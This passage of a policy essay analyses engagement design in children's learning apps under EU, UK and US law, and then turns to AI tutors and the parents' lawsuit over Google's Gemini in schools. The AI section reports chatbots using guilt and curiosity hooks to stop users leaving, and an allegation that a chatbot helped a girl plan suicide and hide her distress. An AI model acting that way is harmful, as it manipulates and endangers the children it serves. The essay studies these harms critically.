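An off switch is particularly weak protection for a young child. The girl who gets out of bed to save her streak is unlikely to look for a setting that would remove it. Her mother might, if she knew about the 8.15 reminder. Opt-in rules also have a drawback, because some families would never turn on reminders, which got more pupils to practise in the Peruvian trial. A reasonable compromise for child accounts would allow plain afternoon reminders by default but leave streak warnings and evening messages off until a parent chose them.

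European Digital Rights would prefer to ban harmful practices for everyone, partly because separate rules for minors lead to more age checks. This concern is fair for a general app but weaker for a product made for seven-year-olds, because the company can apply the stricter rules to every learner.

Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature with an off switch could still break the ban on manipulation, and warns that the switch "should never become a convenient defense". In the fox's case, the company can keep sending the message to every child who leaves the setting alone if the switch satisfies the law. If Article 10 also applies, the company may have to remove the fox's tears. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that compliance with Article 17 is not a defence under Article 10.

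DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from May, had proposed a broader rule that would ban design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. This rule comes close to the duty of loyalty discussed earlier and would not depend on a list of features. It would be harder for a small company to apply, because nearly every commercial product serves its maker's interests to some extent.

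### Scope and vulnerability

Sibony and colleagues welcome much of the Digital Fairness Act but call its title a misnomer, because it would govern unfair practices offline as well as online. They also think the Commission's power to update the rules is too narrow. The Commission could add a new practice to the digital blacklist without a new law, but it could not add an offline one, such as a misleading sales call from a tutoring company. They would let the Commission update the whole blacklist.

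The proposal also changes the description of vulnerable consumers. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new Article 5(3) replaces infirmity with disability and adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, arguing that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how people respond and that companies can detect and use such states. An adult who is merely tired might not meet the new test.

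Age remains on the list, so a seven-year-old would not need to show a grave misfortune. When a practice targets vulnerable people, authorities can judge it from those people's perspective. For the fox, they would consider how a child of that age is likely to react. It is less certain that they could do the same for a 16-year-old revising late at night on an app made for adults, because they would first have to show that the company was targeting people her age.

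## Design codes for children in Britain and the United States

Britain has had a code on children's online services since 2020, while the EU is still negotiating its proposals. The Children's Code comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, and covers services that under-18s are likely to use. California passed its own version in 2022. American courts have blocked important parts of it, partly because companies couldn't tell what it banned.

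### What the Children's Code asks for

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* code contains 15 standards that explain how data protection law applies to children, so it covers a design feature only if the feature uses personal data. A company that ignores the Code does not automatically break the law, but it will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly. The maximum fine for breaking data protection law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

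*Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* explains that the first standard is to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when designing a service. Companies can still pursue commercial interests, but they must give the child's interests that weight when the two conflict. The standard is similar to the duty of loyalty discussed earlier, but it applies only to the use of data.

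The fifth standard is the most relevant to engagement design. The ICO's *Detrimental use of data* tells companies not to use children's data in ways that are obviously harmful to their health or wellbeing, that research has shown to be harmful, or that go against official advice. The ICO says it is not an expert on children's health and relies on other bodies. On reward loops, notifications and autoplay, it follows the UK's Chief Medical Officers, who called for more research and for companies to take a precautionary approach in the meantime. The ICO concludes that data-driven features that make it hard for children to stop using a service are likely to be unfair and therefore unlawful. Unlike under the EU AI Act, a company can't defend such a feature by pointing out that nobody has proved harm.

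The ICO gives four pieces of practical advice. The table adds an invented example of a learning app that goes against each one.

| ICO's advice | Design that goes against it |
|---|---|
| Avoid using personal data to reward longer play | Double points when the software predicts that this child is about to stop |
| Present the option to continue neutrally | "Stop now and you'll lose your streak" |
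| Avoid using personal data to extend a session automatically | A next lesson, chosen from the child's record, that starts by itself |
| Let children pause without losing progress | A level that starts again if she leaves for dinner |

Companies may still use rewards and notifications if they have considered children's needs and made it easy for children to leave without feeling pressured or disadvantaged. A sticker after every fifth lesson would probably pass. The ICO's *Detrimental use of children's information*, a guide to what its auditors look for, also suggests regular reviews to remove addictive features that have appeared since launch. These reviews would be especially useful for a company that lets A/B tests choose its reminders.

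The Code covers only the use of personal data, so it does not cover a character who cries at the same point for every player. A streak records when an identifiable child used the app, so the Code probably covers a simple streak counter, which the AI Act probably does not. The ICO also counts lost time as a harm. A separate summary of the fifth standard, also called *Detrimental use of data*, lists "loss of time" from excessive engagement alongside financial loss.

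The ICO's *Nudge techniques* standard tells companies not to steer children into giving up more data, turning off privacy protections or lying about their age. Companies also should not exploit unconscious associations for these purposes, such as those between certain colours and good outcomes. The standard would rule out a bright green button for sharing a child's location, but not one for starting another lesson.

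### When the Code covers school software

The Code applies to any learning app that children can get directly, for instance through an app store, even if a charity runs it. According to the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, the Code does not apply to software that a school provides if children can't get it directly, the company uses their data only for the school's educational functions, and the company acts solely on the school's instructions. The ICO treats such software as an extension of what the school does offline.

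A company loses this exemption if it uses pupils' data for its own purposes, such as marketing, separate research or product development. The ICO looks at what the company actually does, so the contract alone does not decide whether the exemption applies. The Code probably does not apply to a maths program that uses a pupil's answers only to choose her next problem, but it probably does if the company also uses those answers to test which reward keeps pupils playing longest. The Code could therefore cover one school's product but not another's, even if both show pupils identical streaks.

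This test deals with Prodigy's 4 p.m. prize wheel better than the EU's consumer rules might. A British company that used pupils' data to promote a home version would be pursuing its own commercial purpose, whatever the school had agreed to. When the Code does not apply, ordinary data protection law still does, but the school then has most of the responsibility for software it didn't design.

### The audits of 2024 and 2025

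The ICO audited 28 companies whose products are widely used in British schools and published the results in June 2026 as *Edtech examined*. Most of the companies believed they only followed schools' instructions. But Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a law firm's summary, reports that almost 70% were deciding for themselves how to use some of the data. Under the ICO's guidance, that use could bring them under the Code.

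Most of the companies reused children's data to monitor or develop products, and several used it to train AI features or adaptive learning components. One had sold anonymised pupil profiles to education researchers. Over 40% had never assessed the risks their data use posed to children, often because they wrongly thought this was the school's job. According to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, nearly three-quarters couldn't show that their additional use of the data was fair.

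The audits covered administrative systems as well as classroom apps, and the companies took part voluntarily, as Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit* notes. The percentages therefore describe only these 28 companies and may make the rest of the industry look better than it is. Leiu's summary lists problems with contracts, privacy notices and record-keeping but none with streaks or rewards, so the audits provide little evidence about whether school software keeps children playing. They do show that many companies had the data needed to keep children playing and had not considered the risks.

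The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted 98% of them. It then followed up with the 12 whose data use it considered riskiest. Parents can't find out which companies these are, because the ICO refused a request for the names of those it audited in 2024 (ICO's *IC-393131-T1Y4*, 2025). The ICO has acted more forcefully on engagement in social media. In March 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses children's data to recommend videos, according to BusinessCloud.

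The ICO is preparing a statutory code on children's data in educational software and will use the audits to inform it. On 3 November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said the government was working on a code of practice for edtech products. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports government concern that companies use gamification to increase screen time.

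A week later the Department for Education proposed a certification scheme. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) adds that the government would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if too few companies joined. The proposed standard is vague, but certification could make up for that if an assessor tells a company before launch whether its product passes, which California's law did not provide for.

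### California's version

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act passed unanimously. It covers businesses with online services that under-18s are likely to use, and sets penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. The case has twice reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

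California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act named engagement features only in its requirement that companies write an assessment of a service's risks to children before launching it. The assessment had to cover features that extend use, including autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications. Companies had to plan how to reduce the risks they found, but the requirement did not ban any features. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement because it also made companies judge whether children might see harmful content, which the court held probably violated free speech.

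The clause on manipulative design banned companies from using dark patterns to lead children to provide unnecessary data, give up privacy protections, or do anything the company knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being. A related clause banned uses of a child's personal information that met the same standard for harm, whether or not they involved a dark pattern.

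The Act also restricted profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A company could profile children by default only if it had appropriate safeguards. The profiling also had to be necessary for a feature the child was "actively and knowingly" using, or the company needed a compelling reason why it was in children's best interests. Adaptive difficulty would probably have counted as necessary, since a child doing maths is using the feature that depends on the profile. Using the same profile to time a bedtime reminder would have been much harder to justify, because the child is not using the app when the reminder arrives.

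### Why the court found the wording too vague

On 12 March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, three Ninth Circuit judges kept the block on the dark-pattern clause and on four clauses about data, including those on harmful use and profiling. Under American law, a statute must give ordinary people fair notice of what it bans and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply these requirements more strictly when a law affects speech.

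California argued that the words had plain meanings and together meant meaningful harm to a child's physical state, mental state, or overall health and happiness. It gave examples such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, called these extreme cases and said the Act gave no help with harder ones, such as "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings".

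The judges also objected that the clauses referred to harm to "a child". A product might have millions of young users, and its maker could be liable if any one of them reacted badly.

To explain "best interests", the state pointed to family law, where Californian courts use the phrase when deciding custody. The judges replied that a custody court studies one child's circumstances after hearing evidence, while a company would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its product.

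The state's last argument was that the ban applied only if a company knew, or had reason to know, of a harm. The judges accepted that a knowledge requirement can sometimes rescue a vague law, but only if it is clear what the company has to know. A company might know that a child went to bed ten minutes late without knowing whether that was a "material" detriment. The Act's definition of a dark pattern did not clarify this, because it described the interface and not the harm.

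The ruling partly favoured California. The judges lifted the block on the Act as a whole and on the requirement to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. A maths app for seven-year-olds could easily give every user those protections. But Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the clauses that remain blocked as among the Act's most consequential. The ruling is preliminary. The judges assessed only which side would probably win, and the case has returned to the trial court.

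### Could a designer know in advance?

Suppose 200,000 Californian children use the maths app with the fox, and its designer wants to send the streak warning at 8.15 p.m. Under the Act, she would first need to decide whether the message was a dark pattern, which the Act defines as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". An A/B test could measure how many more children do a lesson because of the message, but not whether it impaired their choice. Judging that requires a theory of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

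The designer would then need to decide whether doing the lesson was materially detrimental. Most children would lose a few minutes of sleep, and some would feel sorry for the fox. These are two of the three harms that the judges considered unclear. If one child in 10,000 lay awake worrying, there would be about 20 such children. The maximum penalty for negligence would be $50,000 if only those children counted as affected, but $500 million if everyone who got the message counted.

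A plain reminder at 4 p.m. is unlikely to be a dark pattern. But if the app used a child's records to send it, the clause on harmful data use could still apply, even if the reminder harmed only one unusually anxious child. The court's objection is persuasive here because a careful designer could not be certain that even a gentle reminder was lawful.

The objection is weaker when a company already has evidence of harm. In the earlier example of an app with surprise rewards, the company's own records showed that children were losing sleep because of the rewards, so it would have had good reason to know they were harmful. The company still benefits from the ruling because NetChoice challenged the wording of the clauses, not their use against a particular company. Lawmakers could meet most of the court's objections by naming lost sleep as a harm, requiring that it affect a substantial number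 of children, and applying the ban once a company's records show the effect.

A British designer would have an easier decision. The fox's message is timed using the child's records and warns that she will lose something if she doesn't continue, and the ICO advises against both. The Children's Code uses words as broad as California's, but the ICO explains them with examples and can tell a company to change a feature without fining it. British courts also can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, so nobody has challenged the Code's wording on that ground, as happened in California.

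### Listing features or stating a standard

In *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, Marmor (2026) points out that other states' design codes also use the terms the court found too vague and may now face similar challenges. States can respond by listing the features they restrict or by defining their standards more precisely.

California has also tried listing specific restrictions. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) restricts feeds that recommend posts based on a user's data. It also bars covered services from sending minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or during school hours in term time, unless a parent agrees.

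Vermont passed a design code in 2025 that takes effect in January 2027. It sets a standard requiring companies to avoid reasonably foreseeable emotional distress and compulsive use among minors. The law defines compulsive use as repetitive use that materially disrupts a major life activity, such as sleeping, eating or learning. This definition addresses the question about sleep loss better than California's code did, but the law doesn't define "materially", and a court might find "emotional distress" as unclear as hurt feelings.

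The table shows how each approach would treat three reminders. SB 976 covers services with personalised feeds, so it would not apply to most learning apps. Its column shows the result if it did.

| Reminder | UK Children's Code | California's design code, as passed | SB 976's notification hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streak warning at 8.15 p.m., timed from the child's records | Against the ICO's advice | Unclear | Allowed |
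| Plain note at 4 p.m. | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Plain note at 12.30 a.m. | Probably against the Code if the child's data chose the time | Unclear | Needs a parent's consent |

The rule based on hours is the easiest to follow, but it doesn't cover the fox, because the girl's bedtime is well before midnight. A list of features can also be too broad. A law that banned streaks by name would include the weekly streaks in Peru and at Khan Academy, which let children take most evenings off. It might not cover an app that replaced its streak with a garden that wilts when the child stays away. A standard could treat the garden and the streak alike, but more companies would be unsure what it allowed.

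A law that lists specific features can also fail in court. A trial judge blocked SB 976's notification limits on free-speech grounds in December 2024, even though the law clearly stated the restricted hours. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld other parts of the Act in September 2025. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, considers the court's recent decisions useful guidance for lawmakers, though she filed a brief supporting the state's design code.

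The best approach for learning software is probably for the law to state a standard, such as making it easy for children to stop, and for a regulator to publish a list of designs that meet it. A company that followed the list would know it complied, and one with a new design could ask the regulator about it. Britain's Code already works roughly like this for products that children use at home.

### What the FTC left out of its children's privacy rule

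The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main federal protection for American children online. The FTC's COPPA rule generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The rule has exceptions, including one for identifiers that a company needs to run its service.

In December 2023 the FTC proposed to narrow these exceptions so that companies would have needed a parent's consent before sending children push notifications that encouraged more use. Companies that used children's data for such prompts would also have had to tell parents, which most apps do not do now. The girl's mother would have learned about the practice behind the fox's 8.15 message before it began.

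The final rule, which the FTC approved in January 2025 and published that April, did not include the limit on notifications. Critics had argued the wording was too broad and would also restrict helpful prompts. The agency said it was still concerned about notifications and other techniques that keep children online, and that it could act against them under its general powers. As the Prodigy complaint showed, those powers are hard to use against pressure that involves no deception.

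The FTC also dropped a proposal on school consent. Its informal guidance has long let schools consent to data collection on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. The proposal would have added this to the rule and required a written agreement giving the school control over the data. The agency did not adopt it because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own rules on pupils' records, which might have conflicted with the proposal.

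The proposal would have been more permissive than the British approach. It would have let companies use pupils' data to improve and develop the service the school had chosen, whereas the ICO treats product development as the company's own purpose. A company could have tested rewards on American pupils with only a school's permission, provided the tests served that product. Without the proposal, schools and companies still depend on the informal guidance, which leaves unclear whether improving a streak feature counts as education.

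## AI tutors in schools and the lawsuit over Gemini

Duolingo's staff write its reminders and an algorithm chooses among them, but an AI tutor composes a new message in reply to what a child types. Nobody at the company reads most of these messages before the child does, which makes the tutor's influence harder to audit than that of a streak or a prize wheel. In December 2026, American parents sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, which is built into software that many schools require pupils to use.

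### How a conversation can hold a child

When a ten-year-old boy working on fractions with a chatbot tutor types that he has to go to dinner, the tutor could say goodbye. It could also tell him that he is a brilliant mathematician, ask one more question, mention the hamster he talked about last week, or offer to finish the exercise for him. Praise can encourage him, a question can check his understanding, a remembered detail can make an example more interesting, and a worked answer can help when he is stuck. But the same responses can also keep him at the screen, or bring him back to it, without teaching him anything.

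The extra question is the hardest to judge, because good tutors ask a lot of questions. An auditor who only counted messages ending in a question mark would rate a patient teacher the same as a chatbot that tries to prolong the conversation. It would be more useful to check whether the question helps with the problem the child is working on, and whether the tutor ends the session when the child says he is leaving.

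Much of the evidence on messages that discourage leaving comes from companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners. The opinion piece *Let's Not Wait for Court Cases to Address Cognitive Harms in Education* (Travers-Hayward, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025). The study analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

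The finding about guilt is weak evidence about school tutors, because the participants were adults, companion apps depend on attachment, and in a classroom the bell ends the session whatever the chatbot writes. The finding about curiosity probably applies more widely. "Before you go, do you want to see a trick that makes this easier?" would sound natural from a maths tutor, and when a child is doing homework alone, there is no bell to end the session.

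Travers-Hayward also cites Fang and colleagues (2025), who followed about a thousand adults using ChatGPT for four weeks and found that people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

There is less evidence about minors. EPIC and Fairplay's *Letter to FTC re Google Gemini* (2025) warned that children might become psychologically dependent on Gemini or turn to it for companionship, but this was a prediction rather than a measured effect. The European Commission's AI Act guidelines raise a similar concern about systems that imitate emotion when talking to children.

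Students' use of AI to save effort is better documented. Travers-Hayward reports a Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 American teenagers, in which 70% used AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 63% said they got answers from the tools, or about 44% of all the teenagers surveyed. A teenager who wants an answer and gets one hasn't been manipulated, though she may not learn much.

The case is different if she set out to learn but the conversation led her to copy. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) uses a method that could detect this. Before starting a maths task with an AI tutor, 106 German ninth-graders chose what they hoped to get from it, such as final solutions or hints without answers. Researchers can compare these choices with what the pupils later request. A pupil who wanted hints but ended up asking for solutions would show a version of the goal drift that Kuo and colleagues describe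 among Duolingo users.

### What the learning trials measured

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads pupils towards an answer through questions. The trial involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the others had their usual lessons. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with the chatbot, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up.

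Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a maths test that an outside firm developed and administered. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited more. If the estimated trend is a straight line, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06.

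Classes in this trial averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and each extra hour was associated with a slightly larger learning gain. The conversations also looked like teaching, with guiding questions making up 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions only 2%. Pupils were mainly seeking answers in 5% of conversations.

However, the trial tested a whole way of running a lesson, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of working in pairs or discussing the topic afterwards. The LearnLM Team describes the teachers' contribution as essential. Google was also evaluating its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance.

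A chatbot can improve pupils' practice scores without improving their learning. In an experiment in Turkish high schools, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and others a version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken on their own. Those with the hint version did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam. A company that looked only at practice scores would have considered both versions very successful.

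The ordinary chatbot did work that the pupils needed to do themselves. Easy practice questions cause the same problem, but a chatbot can remove nearly all of the difficulty. Hints reduce the harm but don't guarantee a benefit. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which neither unrestricted nor guided access to AI changed scores on an unassisted exam, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. In another trial, with 95 construction engineering undergraduates, guided use raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use had almost no effect.

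In two of these three experiments, students with guided AI learned more than students with unguided AI, but they did better than students without AI only in the construction experiment. A tutor can also fail because pupils ignore it, as most did in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy.

### The class action against Google

On 1 December 2026, eight parents sued Google, its AI unit DeepMind and its parent company Alphabet in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. They are suing for themselves and 11 children, and want to represent American students and parents generally. *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they object to how deeply Google has built Gemini into its school products. Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that many American schools give pupils, have a Gemini key on the keyboard and a button on the screen. The chatbot also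 appears in Gmail, Docs and Classroom. According to the parents, school administrators struggle to find all the switches that control it.

The parents want the court to order Google to remove Gemini from Chromebooks, Search and its other products for schools. They are not seeking money. *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 146-page complaint also lists 11 weaker alternatives. One would keep Gemini off until a parent gives verifiable consent, and another would let schools turn off the AI features in Search.

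Faisal counts ten legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, invasion of privacy and, for the Texan pupils, deceptive trade practices. In one claim, the parents argue that Google violated their right to due process. They bring it under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with government authority. Because Google is a private company, the parents will presumably have to show that it acted jointly with public schools.

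No court has tested the parents' allegations. The table lists some of the evidence they cite, as Stanciuc and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products* (2026) describe it.

| Allegation | Evidence the parents cite | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini is damaging pupils' thinking | Test scores fell in districts in Boston, Denver and New York City after Google's AI tools arrived | The order of events, but not the cause |
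| Gemini makes cheating easy | The share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December | Growing use of AI, but not how much of it was Gemini or cheating |
| Gemini is unsafe for children | Gemini 3 Flash scored 24% on the child-safety benchmark KORA, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 70% and 73% | That one model did much worse on this test, but not that it harmed these 11 children |
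| Google knew about the risks | DeepMind research warned of "intellectual deskilling", and the chief executive told staff that "things will go wrong" | General awareness of risk, but not knowledge of harm to pupils |

The KORA scores are probably the strongest of these, because they at least compare Gemini with alternatives. But they measure safety, so they don't support the claim about thinking. The Turkish experiment would be better evidence for that claim, although it did not test Gemini.

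Google said it would review the claims. It described its tools as "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement", according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). It also said that schools control the technology and can manage access and set digital curfews.

One of the main disputes is over how much control schools have. In November, Google turned Gemini and Search off by default for pupils' accounts, but a school that turns Search back on has to accept its AI features. Google told schools it couldn't take AI out of Search. But Los Angeles disabled the AI summaries in Google searches on pupils' devices that same month, so at least some of these features can evidently be blocked. EconoTimes reports that a union of Alphabet workers also petitioned the company to let schools have Search without AI.

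On the day the lawsuit was filed, dozens of members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) reports that the FTC's head of consumer protection told senators the agency was taking the issue "very, very seriously" but would not say whether it had opened an investigation.

### Compulsion more than manipulation

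The parents mainly allege compulsion. Their lawyers accuse Google of using its dominance to "coerce" schools and of treating pupils as a "captive audience", according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). The same press release says Google focused on education "to manipulate young minds" and create lifelong customers, but this describes a motive, not a technique. Making Search conditional on AI pressures the school rather than manipulating the child, who has no choice in the matter.

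Data use is a secondary part of the case. The parents claim invasion of privacy, and an earlier lawsuit accused Google of using pupils' data to improve and market its products. According to GovTech, Google called those allegations false and said it never uses information from its school services for targeted advertising. Data use could become harder to separate from the case's main issue, because a tutor that stores a child's worries holds more sensitive data than one that only records answers about fractions.

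Some of the allegations concern manipulation. According to EconoTimes, the parents allege that Google doesn't make it clear enough that its chatbots are artificial, and that the chatbots may steer children towards their advice and away from family, friends or health professionals. In Noggle's terms, a child who thinks she is confiding in a person has a false belief, and she trusts the chatbot because of it.

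The lawsuit includes a claim under California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in 2026. The law requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. This requirement is one of the few American rules aimed directly at long conversations. But the law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and Google could argue that a homework assistant does not fit that description.

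An earlier case relates more directly to engagement. On 4 November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google in a California court over conversations she had with its AI Mode on a school Chromebook. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by the family's lawyers, alleges that the chatbot told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She survived. By March 2026 she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, often late into the night, and once asked it how to stop.

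If the transcripts confirm this, her request would be good evidence of compulsive use, because it would show a gap between what she wanted to do and what she did. It would not show why she couldn't stop. The cause could have been something in the chatbot's replies, such as the hooks found in companion apps, or her illness, or both. The family is suing for defective design and fraudulent concealment, among other claims, so it doesn't have to prove that Google intended to keep her talking.

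*Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge said she would probably dismiss a lawsuit accusing Google of designing its school tools to maximise engagement while marketing them as safe. She thought Section 230 appeared to bar the claims. This law generally protects online services from liability for content that other people publish. It may protect Google less in the Gemini cases, because Google's own system generates the chatbot's messages.

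### What schools and states restricted in 2026

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, each announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York's moratorium applies to elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's applies to all students. Los Angeles staff can still use Google's AI features.

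State laws restrict screens in general, not just AI, but they apply only to young children. In an August 2026 article, *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating*, Parshall reports that Utah and Alabama in March became the first states to limit classroom screens. Utah bans them from kindergarten to grade 3, except for computer science and testing, and doesn't let schools send devices home with those pupils. Alabama requires its education department to set limits on screen time in early childhood education.

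These rules would keep a six-year-old from using any maths game in class, whether manipulative or good, but they don't restrict what her family downloads at home. Prodigy earned its money from home use, so a classroom ban would remove its route to new customers without changing the version that sells memberships.

Most schools have not followed these examples. In a 2026 EdWeek Research Center survey, 74% of teachers and school leaders said their schools had not cut spending on educational technology in response to parents and had no plans to do so soon. Teachers thought the technology helped pupils' engagement and mastery of skills but harmed their behaviour and well-being. These opinions, though not test results, suggest that a product can do well on the measures a vendor reports and still cause problems the vendor doesn't measure.

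### Proof of benefit before sale

Another approach would be to make companies prove that a product helps children before schools can buy it. The United States has about 13,000 school districts and no central body that checks vendors' claims. Christopher Saldaña, an education researcher, told Parshall that districts can't afford to check the claims themselves and are "often at the mercy" of vendors.

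Travers-Hayward criticises companies for promoting chatbots to children on the basis of learning principles instead of rigorous tests. OpenAI, for example, cites an evaluation of 300 college students as evidence for its study tool for teenagers. A rule requiring proof before sale would at least make companies test the right age group. The Turkish experiment suggests that the test should also measure what pupils can do once they stop using the chatbot.

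Such a rule would be expensive to meet. The trial in Sierra Leone used 48 classes and only just detected a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 would still be worthwhile for a cheap product, but a rough calculation from the trial's margin of error suggests that a similar trial would need about 500 classes to have a good chance of detecting it. Google could afford that, but a small company probably couldn't, so the rule might strengthen Google's dominance, which the parents complain about.

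The proof would also go out of date. Google replaced the model behind Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, so pupils used one version for six weeks and another for the last three. A regulator could require a new trial only after major changes and rely on quicker checks in between. One check would be to have simulated pupils say goodbye to the tutor several hundred times and count how often it tries to keep them from leaving. This would test for manipulation, which a learning trial alone would not rule out, since a tutor could teach fractions well and still make children feel guilty for leaving.

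Public money could fund shared trials, and districts could buy unproven products for a limited time on the condition that their pupils take part in the trials. This would be slower than letting every vendor sell freely, but it would produce evidence that a small company could not afford to gather alone.

### What a ban takes away

The main argument against bans is that some AI tutors seem to work. In a Brookings commentary, *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) argues that AI tutors can have many benefits if companies design them responsibly and build in safeguards. Besides the result from Sierra Leone, several recent trials support this.

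*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, a British platform for GCSE science. Pupils who revised with it scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But nearly a third of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the last one. More of those who dropped out were in the comparison group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

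In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils on the British maths platform Eedi corrected their mistakes about as well with Google's AI tutor, supervised by human tutors, as with human tutors alone. The trial measured immediate success, not exam results. At university level, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised paper exams. That is slightly larger than the gain in Sierra Leone.

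The successful school trials used AI in teacher-led lessons, with tutors supervising, or on a platform built for a particular exam. They provide little evidence for the benefits of a chatbot that appears in a search box when a child looks up volcanoes. A moratorium on all student use removes both kinds of tool, so a 16-year-old revising chemistry loses more under the Los Angeles policy than a seven-year-old does. New York's ban covers some pupils about as old as those in the Sierra Leone trial, but the successful trials described here did not include children under ten.

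Districts could reduce that downside by allowing teacher-led use in older grades while keeping open-ended chatbots off pupils' accounts. They could also use the moratorium to gather evidence. If more schools wanted an AI tutor than a district was ready to allow, the district could choose the first schools by lottery and give pupils in every school that wanted one the same unassisted test at the end of the year.
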